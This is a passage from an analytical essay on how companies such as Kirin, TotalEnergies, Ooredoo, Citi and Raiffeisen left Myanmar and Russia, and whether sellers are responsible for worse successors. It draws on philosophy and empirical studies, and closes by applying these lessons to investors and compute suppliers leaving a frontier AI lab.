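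## Other ways to leave: closing, handing back shares, selling abroad and waiting

Telenor considered surrendering its licence or switching off its network but did neither, so nobody knows who would have ended up with its assets if it had. Other owners in Myanmar and Russia gave back their shares, wound down their businesses or held on to what they owned. Most of these businesses were less dangerous than a phone network, but their owners had to deal with the same two governments.

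### Kirin sells its shares to the brewery

The Japanese brewer Kirin owned 51% of Myanmar Brewery, which sold about 80% of the country's beer. The other 49% belonged to Myanma Economic Holdings (MEHL), the army conglomerate that the United States later cited when it sanctioned Shwe Byain Phyu. Four days after the coup, Kirin announced it would end the partnership, but it hoped to keep brewing in Myanmar.

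MEHL rejected Kirin's proposals and in November 2021 asked a Yangon court to liquidate the brewery, which means closing the company, selling its assets, paying its debts and dividing the rest among the shareholders. Kirin opposed this, even though it wanted to leave, because MEHL would have been able to control the process, according to Myanmar Now's *Japan’s Kirin hits out at military-owned MEHL over unjust legal request*. Kirin obtained an injunction from a Singapore court and began arbitration there, according to its announcement, *Kirin releases statement on arbitration to terminate joint ventures in Myanmar* (Kirin Holdings, 2021). Myanmar Business Today (2022) reported that the Yangon court rejected MEHL's petition in January 2022.

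In February 2022 Kirin decided to leave Myanmar and compared three ways out, according to Kirin Holdings' *Myanmar* (2022). Selling to a third party would have been slow and needed approval from both MEHL and the government. Liquidation would have hurt employees and suppliers. The quickest way was for the brewery to buy back Kirin's shares, and speed was Kirin's top priority. That priority largely determined who would take over, because any successor other than MEHL would have needed MEHL's approval.

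In a share buyback, a company uses its own money to buy out one of its owners, and the remaining owners then own more of it. Suppose the brewery was worth 100, so that Kirin's shares were worth 51 and MEHL's 49. If the brewery paid Kirin 51, it would be worth 49 afterwards and MEHL would own all of it, having gained control but no money. If the brewery paid only 30, it would still be worth 70, and MEHL would be 21 richer without paying anything.

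The brewery paid Kirin 324 billion kyat, about 20.5 billion yen or $156 million, when the deal closed on 23 January 2023, according to Kirin Holdings' stock exchange filing, *（開示事項の経過）Myanmar Brewery Limited の株式譲渡完了に関するお知らせ* (2023). That price implies a value of about 635 billion kyat for the whole brewery, which is 6.6 times its operating profit in 2021, when many people in Myanmar were boycotting its beer, but only 3.6 times its profit in 2020. The price therefore looks low only if one expects beer sales to recover. Kirin lost money either way, since it had paid $560 million for its shares in 2015, according to Brauwelt's *Japan's Kirin exits Myanmar business with military-linked partner* (2022).

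Justice For Myanmar's *Kirin Holdings’ irresponsible exit will continue its complicity* (2022) called the deal a windfall for the army. The army gained little money at first, because the brewery spent more than three times its 2021 operating profit on buying Kirin out. Its lasting gain was control over the brewery's dividends. Kirin had suspended payments to MEHL in November 2020, and once Kirin left, no other shareholder could withhold money. At 2021 profit levels, MEHL's claim on the brewery's earnings rose from about 3 billion yen a year to about 6 billion, before tax. Kirin had also not said what would happen to the dividends it had withheld, so the army may have received those too.

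Justice For Myanmar thought Kirin should have denied the army the money and compensated the workers. Liquidation might not have achieved this, since MEHL could have bought the brewery's equipment and brands from a liquidator it influenced. If Kirin had stayed and kept withholding dividends, the army would have received less money for as long as that arrangement lasted, but Kirin would have remained its business partner.

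Kirin got MEHL and the brewery to agree not to worsen employees' pay or other conditions for a year, and staff received three months' extra salary before the handover. These terms did not help the people the army was attacking. Telenor is not known to have obtained a comparable promise for its employees from M1 Group.

The exit satisfied an important investor, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned 1.22% of Kirin and had put the company under observation because of its partnership with MEHL. *Recommendation to terminate observation of Kirin Holdings Co Ltd* (2023), by the fund's advisory Council on Ethics, recommended ending the observation because Kirin no longer had a partnership with MEHL or any business in Myanmar. It mentions the buyback but does not discuss what the army gained from it. An investor that judges companies this way gives them a reason to leave regardless of who takes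 over.

### TotalEnergies and Chevron give up their shares in Yadana

The French energy company TotalEnergies ran Yadana, a gas field off Myanmar's coast, and owned 31% of it. Its partners were the American company Chevron, Thailand's state-controlled PTTEP, and Myanma Oil and Gas Enterprise (MOGE), a state company that the junta had taken over. About 70% of the gas went to Thailand, and the rest helped provide around half the electricity in Yangon, Myanmar's largest city.

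Campaigners wanted the payments to MOGE to stop. TotalEnergies (2022) said in its withdrawal announcement that it could not stop them, because the Thai buyer paid MOGE most of the money directly. The company had also asked the French authorities about sanctions that would put all the partners' revenue into escrow accounts, where a third party holds money until certain conditions are met. It found no way to do this while gas production continued.

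TotalEnergies gave six months' notice in January 2022 and left on 20 July, receiving nothing for its shares. Under the partners' agreement, the others would divide a departing partner's stake among themselves unless they objected, and MOGE had no reason to refuse free shares.

Chevron took longer to leave, announcing plans to sell its interest in February 2023, according to Enerdata's *Chevron withdraws its interest from Yadana gas project in Myanmar*. The planned buyer was a Canadian company, MTI Energy, but Justice For Myanmar (2024) reported that the sale seemed to have fallen through after pressure from civil society. Chevron withdrew effective 1 April 2024, and its stake went to the two remaining partners, according to Reuters' *Chevron Hands Over Stake in Myanmar Gas Field to Junta, PTTEP*. The table gives each partner's share of the field.

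| Partner | Before July 2022 | After TotalEnergies left | After Chevron left |
|---|---|---|---|
| TotalEnergies | 31.2% | None | None |
| Chevron | 28.3% | 41.1% | None |
| PTTEP | 25.5% | 37.1% | 63.0% |
| MOGE | 15.0% | 21.8% | 37.0% |

The two companies' withdrawals therefore raised the junta's share, held through MOGE, from $15 to $37 of every $100 that the partners earned from the field. Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar* (2022) had warned of this effect the day before TotalEnergies left.

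Chevron's sale to MTI Energy would have left the state company, MOGE, with a 21.8% stake. If campaigners did stop that sale, they kept the shares from a buyer they distrusted, but MOGE gained another 15 percentage points. MTI might have been a bad owner in other ways. But a campaign against a buyer needs some idea of who gets the shares if the buyer withdraws, and at Yadana the partners' agreement already specified that.

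The exits still left a foreign company, PTTEP, operating the field. TotalEnergies announced that all its employees in Myanmar had been offered jobs there on the same pay and conditions (TotalEnergies, 2022). The two companies also set up a fund to continue development work in communities along the pipeline. Gas kept flowing to Yangon's power stations, a supply that an abrupt closure would have put at risk.

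Shareholders of TotalEnergies and Chevron gave up valuable stakes when the companies left. People in Myanmar were also harmed if the junta spent its larger share on the war. Under the agreement, the partners got the shares for nothing. Refusing compensation probably reassured people who thought TotalEnergies was leaving for profit, but it did not keep any money from MOGE.

### Ooredoo sells to a Singapore company

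Telenor's junta-approved handover left Ooredoo, a Qatari company, as the last foreign-owned phone operator in Myanmar. In September 2022 Ooredoo agreed to sell its whole Myanmar business to a Singapore company, Nine Communications. Ooredoo was due to receive the equity price of $162 million, according to its announcement as carried by The Peninsula. Many headlines instead gave the enterprise value, $576 million. The deal still needed approval from Myanmar's regulators.

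In Gulf Times' *Ooredoo to divest its stake in OAI*, chief executive Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo attributes the sale to a review of the group's strategy, not to principle, and says the Myanmar business was performing at its strongest. Total Telecom's *Ooredoo bails out of Myanmar in $576m unit sale* describes a business that was quickly losing millions of subscribers. Those losses are a more convincing reason to sell than the strategy review.

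Ooredoo's buyer was a nominally foreign company, Nine Communications. It was formed only in July 2022, two months before the deal, and its listed director appears to be a Singapore lawyer, according to Thai PBS World's *Last international telco in Myanmar sold*. Its owners were Link Family Office, a conglomerate, and Nyan Win, a Burmese executive with 40 years in telecoms. He had reportedly worked at the state operator, Myanma Posts and Telecommunications, according to Bangkok Post's *Last foreign-owned telco to quit Myanmar*.

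Many experienced Burmese telecoms executives would be expected to have worked at the state phone company, so such a career isn't evidence of loyalty to the army. Rights groups still criticised the sale, and some critics alleged that the people behind it were close to the military. The buyer was only two months old and had no record that could settle the question. M1 Group also used a Singapore company to buy Telenor Myanmar, and a local firm soon owned most of it. A buyer's place of registration is therefore very weak evidence of who will control the business.

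The other reported bidders were a Burmese conglomerate, a local pay-television company and Singapore's Campana Group. Even if Ooredoo had preferred a bidder with no ties to Myanmar, it would have faced the same regulators who had refused to let M1 own a network alone.

Ooredoo sold the parent of the company that ran the network, so the stored customer records would go with it, as in Telenor's sale. The sale would also remove the last foreign-owned alternative for customers who had left ATOM, Telenor's former network, because they distrusted its new owner. If the critics are right about the buyers, these customers would suffer much of the harm.

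### Closing a business in Russia

Few large companies left Russia by closing. Kept counted 183 exits, of which 14 were closures or suspensions. Suspensions can be temporary, so presumably fewer than 14 were liquidations.

An owner that liquidates a factory has to pay off its staff and creditors, and gets only what the machines and buildings fetch separately. Selling the parts separately also makes the factory less useful to a successor, because whoever buys a bottling line doesn't get the workers, brands and customers, but the line itself still exists. MEHL's petition against Myanmar Brewery shows that the choice of liquidator can matter as much as the choice of buyer.

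Closure is more effective when most of the business consists of things that end by themselves, such as bank loans. If a bank stops lending, its loan book shrinks as customers repay, without anyone having to destroy or sell it, and a later buyer gets a much smaller bank.

Citi, the American bank, took roughly this route. In April 2021, before the full-scale invasion, it had decided to leave consumer banking in Russia as part of a worldwide reorganisation. In March 2022 it extended the exit to other business lines. It wound down many services and kept the essential ones, according to FTF News' *Citi pulls all operations out of Russia*.

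In early 2026 Citi completed the sale of what was left of its Russian business to Renaissance Capital, an investment bank founded in Russia in 1995. President Putin had reportedly approved the deal in November 2025, according to American Banker's *Citi completes sale of its last remaining Russian unit*. The business still had about 800 employees, according to Citi, as well as a banking licence and useful clients. Renaissance Capital plans to rename it RenCap Bank and keep serving American, British and European investment banks and funds, according to The Moscow Times' *Renaissance Capital Completes Buyout of Citibank's Russian Operations* (2026). Citi reduced what Renaissance Capital received by running down the business before the sale, but a Russian owner still took over a working bank.

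The two sides have not disclosed the price. Retail Banker International reported that Citi had expected a pre-tax loss of nearly $1.2 billion, mostly from currency translation. When the rouble falls, a Russian subsidiary is worth fewer dollars, and accounting rules let the parent keep those losses out of its profits until it sells. Citi put these accumulated losses at $1.6 billion when the sale closed. Because they came from the falling rouble, they were not a gain for the buyer.

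Citi also estimated that the sale would add about $4 billion to its core capital measure in the first quarter of 2026. Of this, $1.6 billion only reversed the effect of the currency losses. The real improvement of around $2.4 billion came largely from no longer having to hold capital against Russian assets. A bank can therefore have a strong financial reason to complete a sale even if the buyer pays almost nothing. This makes it easier for the bank to leave, but also makes it less likely to hold out for a better successor.

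### Raiffeisen waits and shrinks

Raiffeisen Bank International (RBI), an Austrian bank, has been shrinking its Russian subsidiary but has not managed to sell it. The subsidiary's loans fell by two-thirds, from 13.7 billion euros at the start of the war to 4.5 billion by late 2025, according to The International's *Raiffeisen Bank Profit Rises 21% as Russian Losses Deepen*. Deposits fell by only 38%. RBI can refuse to make new loans, but customers decide when to withdraw their money, so it pays no interest to discourage them from keeping it there.

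This policy has the awkward side effect of making deposits profitable, because the bank pays nothing for them and can still earn interest on the money. The Russian bank had the best operating result and interest margin of any RBI subsidiary in the first nine months of 2025, according to Oninvest's *Raiffeisen Banks 2025 report*. A bank can shrink a great deal in Russia and still make profits, which the state taxes.

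Waiting has also been expensive for Raiffeisen Bank International (RBI). A Russian court ordered RBI's subsidiary there to pay about 2 billion euros in damages to Rasperia Trading, a shareholder in the Austrian construction company Strabag. Rasperia sued the subsidiary only because of the subsidiary's corporate connection to another Strabag shareholder. The damages exceed the group's 2025 profit outside Russia, which RBI's *Preliminary results 2025* puts at 1.443 billion euros. RBI later set aside another 339 million euros for a new Rasperia lawsuit.

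RBI kept control of its bank, so no worse owner has taken over. But Rasperia obtained a large sum from the bank without buying any shares. An owner that waits in order to keep assets out of the wrong hands has to consider the courts as well as the risk of seizure, since a court can take a company's money even if the owner keeps legal ownership.

Johann Strobl, the RBI chief executive who oversaw most of the wait, announced his departure in December 2025 with the Russian bank still unsold, and Michael Höllerer was to succeed him in July 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Raiffeisen CEO Departs, Leaving Russia Dilemma to Successor* (2025). By April 2026 the Russian bank had practically stopped lending. That month Erwin Hameseder, who chairs RBI's supervisory board, told shareholders that RBI was still trying to sell but called it a "Sisyphean task", according to Interfax's *RBI continuing to work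 on selling Russian business, reports difficulties* (2026).

If RBI eventually sells, the buyer will get a bank with few loans, along with its licence, payment systems, trained staff and whatever deposits remain. These may be worth more to a Russian buyer than the loans, since banks can make new loans quite quickly.

### Which exits kept assets from a bad owner

The table compares these exits with Telenor's sale and with Carlsberg's sale of Baltika to two local managers.

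| Exit | Who gained control | What the seller received | What the successor did not get | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telenor, phone network | A firm close to the army; now uncertain | $50 million, less than the cash it left behind | Very little | Customers whose records passed on |
| Carlsberg, brewery | Two long-standing employees | About $320 million | Businesses in Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan | Carlsberg's shareholders |
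| Kirin, brewery | The army's conglomerate | About $156 million | The cash the brewery spent on the buyback | Kirin's shareholders; people facing a richer army |
| TotalEnergies and Chevron, gas field | PTTEP, with MOGE's share rising to 37% | Nothing | Nothing | Their shareholders; people facing a richer junta |
| Ooredoo, phone network | Nine Communications, under the 2022 agreement | $162 million agreed | Probably very little | Customers, if the critics are right |
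| Citi, bank | Renaissance Capital | Undisclosed | Services that Citi had wound down | Citi's shareholders; clients who lost services |
| Raiffeisen, bank | Nobody new so far | Nothing so far | Two-thirds of the loans, if it sells | Raiffeisen's shareholders |

Having another acceptable partner made the biggest difference in Myanmar. When Kirin left, the army's conglomerate was the only remaining shareholder, so it got the whole brewery. At Yadana, PTTEP took most of the shares and ran the field. But this protection weakens as partners leave. If PTTEP also withdrew on the same terms, MOGE would own everything. A partner who wants to leave should therefore consider who else is likely to go, and in what order.

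The contracts signed at the start mattered nearly as much. MEHL could veto any buyer Kirin found, and the Yadana agreement passed shares to a state company for free. Both foreign owners had accepted these terms, or bought into them, years before the coup. They might have negotiated a right to sell to an outsider then, or a rule that a departing partner's shares go first to partners the state doesn't control. Once the army was in power, it had no reason to agree to such protections. Even a good contract is only a partial defence. Telenor had no partner with a veto, but the junta used its power of regulatory approval instead.

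It also helped if a company could shrink the asset before leaving. Citi and Raiffeisen could stop lending and leave less for a successor, but the owners of a gas field had no similar way to shrink it. Telenor's call records were more like the loans, because routine deletion before the coup might have left a smaller archive.

What the seller received was a poor guide to who benefited, as it was when Renault and Heineken sold for a token price. The payment to Kirin left the army with a less wealthy brewery than a free transfer would have. Leaving without compensation may show that an owner isn't profiting from its exit, but it is also a gift to the successor if the successor would otherwise have had to pay.

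## Is a seller responsible for what a worse owner does?

Some people argue that an owner should not leave if its successor would do more harm. By this replacement argument, Kirin should have remained the army's partner in Myanmar Brewery, because it was withholding dividends from the army and nobody could do so after it left. Philosophers debated the same problem decades before these exits, mostly with examples about jobs.

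### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George is a young chemist in poor health who can't find work, and the strain is hurting his small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to a man with no scruples who will probably speed up the research.

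Someone who judges actions only by their results should apparently tell George to accept the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong. He rejected the idea he called negative responsibility, that if I knowingly let a worse outcome happen, I am responsible for it even when another person brings it about. He held that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does". If George accepted, he would be letting another man's plans make him give up the convictions he has built his life on.

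Williams thought it could sometimes be right to do harm oneself to prevent a greater harm. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, but offers to free the other nineteen if a visitor named Jim kills one. The villagers beg Jim to accept, and Williams supposed that Jim probably should.

Williams's point about doing the harm oneself applies fairly well to companies, even though a company, unlike its directors and staff, has no convictions of its own to betray. If Telenor had stayed in Myanmar to keep out a worse owner, its own employees would have kept looking up the call records of people the junta wanted to arrest. A customer in hiding might care only whether fewer people were arrested, not who looked up the records. Like the villagers, that customer could reasonably ask Telenor to stay, provided Telenor would protect more people than its successor.

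### When an action makes no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover, who examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), was more sympathetic to judging by results. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course summary of the essay, Glover held that an action isn't wrong if it makes no difference, but he thought people often believe they make no difference when they do.

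In one of Glover's examples, there are 100 bandits and 100 villagers, and each villager has a lunch of 100 baked beans. If each bandit stole one plate, each would have taken somebody's lunch. Suppose instead that each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all the plates end up empty. He counts each bandit as having stolen 100 beans, or one lunch.

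The same reasoning applies to a foreign company that argues its taxes are too small to affect a war. The company should count its share of the harm, however small. But the bandit example doesn't settle the matter if a successor would pay the same taxes. If another bandit is waiting to eat whatever this one leaves, the villagers go hungry either way, so the answer depends on whether a successor really exists.

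Glover also pointed out that small actions can set off larger ones. When a political party loses a few voters, others may give up on it too. Exits can have similar effects. At the Yadana gas field, each departure left fewer foreign partners to share the next departing partner's stake with the junta's company. An owner can miss such effects if it considers only its immediate replacement.

### What staying does for the wrongdoer

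Even a reluctant George would be doing weapons research, and the laboratory would gain a competent chemist. Owners who stay also help the wrongdoer by paying taxes, maintaining equipment and training staff, and a well-known foreign company's presence reassures other investors and makes the government look somewhat more respectable.

Much of this help continues after a sale, because the new owner also pays taxes and needs trained staff. The respectability is harder to replace, because a junta gains little when a firm run by its friends expresses confidence in the country. Depriving the government of that respectability is a good reason to leave when a company's presence matters mainly as an endorsement, but a weaker one when the company runs something the government can use against people.

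### Anyone can say the next owner would be worse

An owner that earns money by staying has a motive to believe its successor would be worse. That belief can't be proved wrong while the owner stays, because nobody sees what the successor would have done. Glover worried that people would use his principle to excuse terrible behaviour, and discussed whether only a few should know about it. Keeping the principle secret would hardly help here, since company executives can easily think of the argument themselves.

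This reasoning also causes a problem when many people follow it. If each chemist takes the job to keep out someone more eager, the laboratory never has trouble recruiting, and some of those reluctant chemists may be wrong about who would otherwise have been hired. Williams doubted that George's choice would influence others, because George has no public role. A large company's choice is much more visible, and its competitors may cite it to justify their own.

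The replacement argument could still be true, but an owner who relies on it should have to give evidence. The owner could name its likely successors and say what each would do that it refuses to do. Telenor had a good example in live interception, which it never switched on, but a much weaker case on stored call records, because it met every request for them after the coup. The owner could also decide in advance which demand would make it leave, so that it doesn't use "someone else would be worse" to justify one concession after another.

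### Why a sale differs from a refusal

If George turns down the job, he gives his rival nothing, because the laboratory and the vacancy already existed. Suppose instead that George owns the laboratory and sells it to his keener rival, along with the notebooks and the staff. George has accepted the buyer, taken his money and given him the means to do the research, so he can hardly claim that he merely declined to take part.

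How much this matters depends on the sale. Telenor had a limited choice of buyer and received less money than it left behind in the business, so handing over the customer records and interception equipment seems to matter more than the payment. TotalEnergies' departure from Yadana was closer to a refusal, because it received nothing and an old agreement determined who got its shares. But TotalEnergies had chosen to accept that agreement.

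Sellers make their own version of the replacement argument when they say the buyer would have got what it wanted anyway. Politicians use it to defend selling weapons to oppressive governments, saying the victims are no worse off than they would have been without the sale. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the "inconsequence argument" and replies that such sales often do leave the victims worse off.

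The argument that the buyer would have got the goods anyway is more plausible when many suppliers offer them. A government that can't buy rifles in one country may find them in another, but only Telenor held the records of its 18 million customers in Myanmar. The seller of a unique asset can use the argument only if the buyer could have taken the asset by force or got it if the seller had left in another way. Telenor could say this with some justification, since soldiers had already broken into its data centres.

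The seller's attitude may matter too. *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, an essay on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, observes that some exporters intend to sell whether or not the sale makes a difference to innocent people. If intentions can make an act wrong, such an exporter can be criticized even if the sale changes nothing. A company that sells without finding out what its buyer plans to do is in a similar position.

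The most defensible view is that a seller is responsible for the risk it added, to the extent that it could have foreseen and reduced that risk. The new owner is still mainly responsible for what it does. A seller that chose the least dangerous buyer available and removed what it safely could has little to apologise for, even if things go badly. The OECD reaches a similar position differently, by distinguishing between causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it.

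### Adding up the possible owners

To judge the added risk, a seller has to consider everyone who might end up with the asset. It can multiply the probability of each final owner by the harm expected under that owner, and add up the results:

Expected harm of an exit = (probability of owner A × harm under A) + (probability of owner B × harm under B) + …

The probabilities have to add up to 1, and the list should include owners who could get the asset only through a resale or a seizure.

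Suppose a foreign company owns a chemical plant that does 6 units of harm a year. A specialist firm offers to buy it and would install better filters, reducing the harm to 4. But the specialist has large debts, and there is a 50% chance that it will soon resell the plant to a local businessman who would switch the filters off, raising the harm to 10. The expected harm of selling is then 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, so staying is better. The same is true whenever the chance of a resale is above one in three.

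The company might lose the plant even if it stays. The table adds a 25% chance that the state seizes the plant and runs it badly enough to do 12 units of harm. It also shows what happens if a clause in the sale contract reduces the chance of a resale to 20%.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sell, ignoring any resale | 1 × 4 | 4 |
| Sell, with a 50% chance of resale | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 | 7 |
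| Sell, with a 20% chance of resale | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 | 5.2 |
| Stay, ignoring any seizure | 1 × 6 | 6 |
| Stay, with a 25% chance of seizure | 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 12 | 7.5 |

Once the company counts the chance of seizure, selling is slightly better than staying even without the clause, and clearly better with it. The clause reduces harm by 1.8 units a year, so the company should be willing to accept a somewhat lower price to get it.

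The ranking changes easily, so a seller who wants a particular answer can probably find estimates to support it. Sellers could reduce this risk by writing down their estimates before negotiations start and revising them when something important happens. Telenor, for instance, would have had to revise its estimates in November 2021, when it learned that M1 Group would probably have to resell a majority stake.

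The calculation also leaves out things that matter. It treats harm the company does itself as equal to harm its successor does, which is what Williams objected to. It counts a guaranteed harm of 7 the same as an even chance of 4 or 10, though people may accept almost any other loss to avoid the 10 if it means deaths. It ignores who gets hurt, so a sale that protects the plant's workers but poisons the village downstream could have the same total as one that does the reverse.

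### Selling shares or voting them

The replacement argument assumes that an owner can do some good by staying. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) examined this assumption in *Exit versus Voice*, using a mathematical model of small shareholders in polluting companies. "Exit" means selling shares or boycotting products, and "voice" means voting or pressing management to change.

In the model, each company can pollute or pay to become clean. Investors care about other people to different degrees. An investor who gives other people's benefits a weight of 0.01 would give up $1 if it brought others more than $100 in benefits.

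Broccardo and colleagues illustrate voting with the American chemical company DuPont. In 1984 it could have burned a toxic waste called PFOA for about $19 million, but it polluted the Ohio River instead, doing harm that Zingales and another researcher, Roy Shapira, later put at $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so burning the waste would have cost it $3.8 million. The family would have wanted this only if its weight on other people's welfare was above roughly 0.01. (The calculation is hypothetical, because there is no evidence that the family was involved in the decision.)

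Preventing $350 million of harm would have cost an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market 19 cents. Almost anyone who cares at all about others would pay that. So if most shareholders care even a little and can vote on the question, they will choose to clean up whenever doing so costs less than the harm.

Selling shares works less well. It lowers the share price, which gives managers a reason to clean up, but the lower price also attracts investors who don't mind the pollution. If a fraction *m* of investors refuse to hold dirty companies, the fraction of companies that become clean is

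*m* − *k* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

*k* is higher when cleaning up costs more and when other investors are readier to buy the unwanted shares. In the main case that Broccardo and colleagues study, *k* lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.8, a campaign that persuades 20% of investors cleans up only about 7% of companies, and persuading half of investors cleans up 30%.

Few investors would join such a campaign, because each would give up some profit for a small effect. With DuPont's figures, nobody sells unless some investors have a weight of at least about 0.04, far more than voting requires. Selling can even make society worse off by pushing companies into a clean-up that costs more than the harm it prevents.

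These results depend on most shareholders caring at least slightly about others. If most are entirely selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling may achieve something. Voting is also useless to small shareholders when one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook. A selfish bidder could buy a company that its shareholders had cleaned up and make it dirty again. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns to sell shares can change public opinion and politics, which their model doesn't cover.

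The model fits some of the exits from Myanmar better than others. Kirin's majority stake gave it real power over the brewery's dividends, but Telenor owned all of its subsidiary and still couldn't overrule the junta. The model also can't show whether new owners behave worse, which takes evidence, because the people who buy the unwanted shares in it don't run the companies any differently.

### What happened at polluting plants after a sale

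In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) tracked 1,105 American industrial plants that were sold in 888 deals between 2000 and 2020. They compared changes in toxic chemical releases, which such plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), at sold and unsold plants, allowing for differences between chemicals, industries and states.

Pollution did not fall after the sales, and the plants did no more to reduce it than before. The estimated changes in pollution were slightly positive but too small to distinguish from zero. The average buyer in this setting was therefore no better an owner than the seller, and not demonstrably a worse one.

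The sellers nevertheless benefited. Duchin and colleagues found that after a sale, companies talked more about environmental progress in calls with investors and received higher ratings for social and environmental conduct. The EPA also took action against them less often, though some decline is expected when a company has fewer polluting plants. None of these changes followed sales of non-polluting assets. An environmental scandal or fine also roughly doubled the chance that a company would sell a polluting plant.

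Compared with the sellers, the buyers were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be private companies and 5.1 points less likely to have an environmental and social rating. Many buyers already did business with the seller, so the seller could keep using the plant's products without owning the plant. A company that sells a plant to its own supplier can still influence how the plant is run, and it looks bad if it doesn't try.

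The finding on pollution should be treated with caution. Companies choose which plants to sell, and matching sold plants with similar unsold ones can't remove every difference between them. Buyers under less public scrutiny might also report their releases less carefully. And the tests may have missed changes that would matter locally. Duchin and colleagues calculate that they could detect a change of 2 to 3% of the standard deviation, a measure of how much releases vary. But a few plants release so much that they inflate the standard deviation, and 3% of it is at least 490 pounds of a chemical a year, more than the median release of 483 pounds.

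Studies of other sales had similar results on average, with some exceptions. *Impacts of ownership changes on emissions and industrial production* (Chlond and Germeshausen, 2025) found that emissions did not change at European facilities that stayed open under a new owner. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a worldwide study, estimates that after the Paris climate agreement companies sold assets responsible for 369 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, largely from Europe to less visible owners elsewhere. This figure measures the emissions of the assets sold, not an increase in emissions.

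Some buyers do improve what they buy. Bai and Wu (2026), in *Private Equity and Gas Emissions*, compared 102 American power plants bought by private equity firms with 102 similar plants. Carbon dioxide per unit of electricity fell by 4.2% at the purchased plants, almost entirely because they used less fuel. The plants' spending on pollution control, which brings in no money, did not change significantly. Bai and Wu also describe a study of oil and gas companies by Bellon (2025), which found that private equity buyers reduced toxic pollution where they faced a high risk of having to pay for environmental damage and increased it where that risk was low.

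Bellon's result may help to explain why some sales go much worse than the average. In January 2021 Shell, Eni and Total (now TotalEnergies) sold their drilling rights in Nigeria's Umuechem oilfield to a local company backed by private equity. Flaring, the burning of unwanted gas, rose nearly ninefold immediately after the sale, according to Quartz's *Oil companies are selling assets in a way that harms the climate*. One case can't show how common such increases are, but the new owner had no climate targets and did not answer to public shareholders, so it had less reason than the sellers to limit flaring.

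The American plants had the same regulator before and after they were sold, which probably limited how much worse a new owner could be. The buyers of Telenor's network answered to a junta that wanted the surveillance, so a seller in Telenor's position has little reason to be reassured by the American averages.

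## Leaving a frontier AI lab: what changes hands and which lessons apply

Telenor owned its whole Myanmar business, so the buyer got everything in the data centres. Few backers of a frontier AI lab own it outright. Most own a minority of the shares or sell the lab computing power, and after they leave, the lab keeps the same managers and models.

Of a lab's assets, people worry most about the model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. A lab also has researchers, unpublished methods, computing contracts and its users' stored conversations. How much of this a successor gets depends on who is leaving.

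| Who leaves | What a successor gets | What doesn't change hands |
|---|---|---|
| Minority investor | Shares, perhaps with votes; a board seat or access to information only if the agreements allow it | Weights, staff and user data |
| Cloud or chip supplier | Computing capacity, which goes to the next customer | The lab itself; any licence or copy of the weights that the supplier keeps |
| Controlling owner | The whole company, including the weights | Only what the owner removes first |

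### Shares with and without votes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its share structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing on the stock market. Class A shares have one vote each, and Class N shares, which belong mainly to business partners, have none. The seven co-founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most questions. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

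Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, all in Class N shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Neither company can vote its shares, but Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, who would then have voting rights that Amazon and Google lack.

Amazon's 1.94 billion shares imply a total of about 13.3 billion. If Google were the only other holder without votes, someone who bought Amazon's whole stake would own about 17% of the voting shares. The co-founders' 50.1% of the votes is set aside first, so the buyer would have about 8.4% of all votes. The real figure would be a little higher, because several chip companies also hold non-voting Class N shares.

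A buyer with 8% of the vote could not defeat the co-founders or vote on the directors the trust elects, but would still be one of the most prominent outside voices in the company. The co-founders' control may also weaken with time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the trust will run the company once enough co-founders have left. A seller who relies on the co-founders to restrain a bad buyer therefore needs enough of them to stay.

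### Suppliers of chips and computing power

Amazon and Google also rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models, keeping a fee on those sales. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Together, these commitments average nearly $28 billion a year.

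A major computing supplier could put far more pressure on a lab than a shareholder without votes could. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more, so Anthropic would struggle to replace Google or Amazon quickly. But the suppliers are presumably bound by the same contracts and might have to pay heavily to get out of them.

When a chip supplier stops serving an AI lab, the successor is whoever uses the chips next. If Google stopped serving Anthropic because it thought the lab was reckless, it could use the freed chips for Gemini, its own competing model, or rent them to a lab with weaker safeguards. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies might give priority to their own needs or to competitors they have invested in. A supplier that leaves over safety therefore needs a rule about its next customers, because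 otherwise it may only move the same computing power to a different lab.

Some suppliers are also lenders. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for chip rent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If the contract allowed Broadcom to sell those notes and it did, the buyer would become a major creditor of Anthropic. Creditors have little say over a company until it can't pay its debts, and then they have a great deal. An exit plan that covered only shares would overlook who might end up holding this debt.

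### Microsoft's separate ties to OpenAI

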